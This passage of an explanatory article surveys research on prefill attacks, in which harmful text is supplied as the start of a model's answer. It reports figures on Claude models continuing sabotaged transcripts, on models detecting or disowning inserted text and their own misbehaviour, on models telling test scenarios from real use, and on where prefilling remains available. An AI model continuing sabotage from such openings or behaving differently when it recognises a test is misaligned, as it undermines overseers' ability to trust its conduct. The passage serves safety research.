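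The institute tested only Claude models in both rounds, so its results don't show how OpenAI's or Google's models compare. The result is also hard to track across releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports less misaligned behaviour overall than in Mythos 5, but its table of contents lists no separate section for the institute's continuation test.

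Such failures may be partly due to which situations training covers. Anthropic says that at the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. Adding tools to those chats substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Anthropic also warns that training on situations like those in a test can suppress bad behaviour in those situations without suppressing it in others. Training on sabotaged transcripts could therefore lower the 14% figure without showing much about how the model would behave elsewhere.

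### When the model knows it did not write the opening

These tests work best if the model treats the supplied text as its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) checked whether models do this. They asked harmless either-or questions, such as whether a model would choose independent or blockbuster games, and kept those the model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then supplied text that favoured the other choice, as the start of the answer, as reasoning, or as a complete earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of its previous text came from someone else.

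Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the type, and never disowned unaltered text. When asked in the most effective way, it detected 95% of the supplied reasoning. It returned to its usual preference in nearly half of the cases with supplied reasoning, often without identifying the text as foreign. Across models, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost uncorrelated.

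Opus 4.5 denied writing transcripts of serious misbehaviour 88% of the time when shown them. There is no control for this figure because it is hard to get the model to produce such transcripts itself, so it might have denied writing anything sufficiently bad, even its own work. A denial also does not always mean that a model recognised the text as not its own, since Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work in a coding test. Hidden formatting tags also revealed that some of the text had been supplied.

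A model that recovers because it recognises someone else's writing may not recover from its own mistakes, so the test may make it look safer than it is. Trainers who borrow harmful openings from other models face the same problem. The institute faces a broader version of it, because every model it tested could distinguish its scenarios from real use when prompted.

### Who can still supply the opening

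In 2025 Anthropic's documentation still recommended prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it to continue, to skip preambles or get output in a fixed format, though Anthropic did not support prefills with extended thinking. Anthropic generally no longer lets outside users prefill answers for Claude Opus 4.6 and later models. Prefilling remains available elsewhere. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies.

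Withdrawing prefills is an easy defence against one attack, but it doesn't make the model better at recovering from a bad start. It doesn't help when a suffix, an unlucky random draw or another agent produces that start. It also blocks only unfinished turns, not complete ones inserted earlier in a conversation.

The research organisation FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that developers of models with public weights can't disable prefilling or repair copies already in circulation. It adds that people with little skill can reuse a single working attack string for many requests. These developers have to build any ability to recover from a bad start into the weights before release.

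General safety rankings are a poor guide to which models have that ability. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1 that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold under "common adversarial techniques". The company tests open models locally, without safety classifiers, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do. But the launch summary does not mention harmful openings, and the index uses a single score for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.
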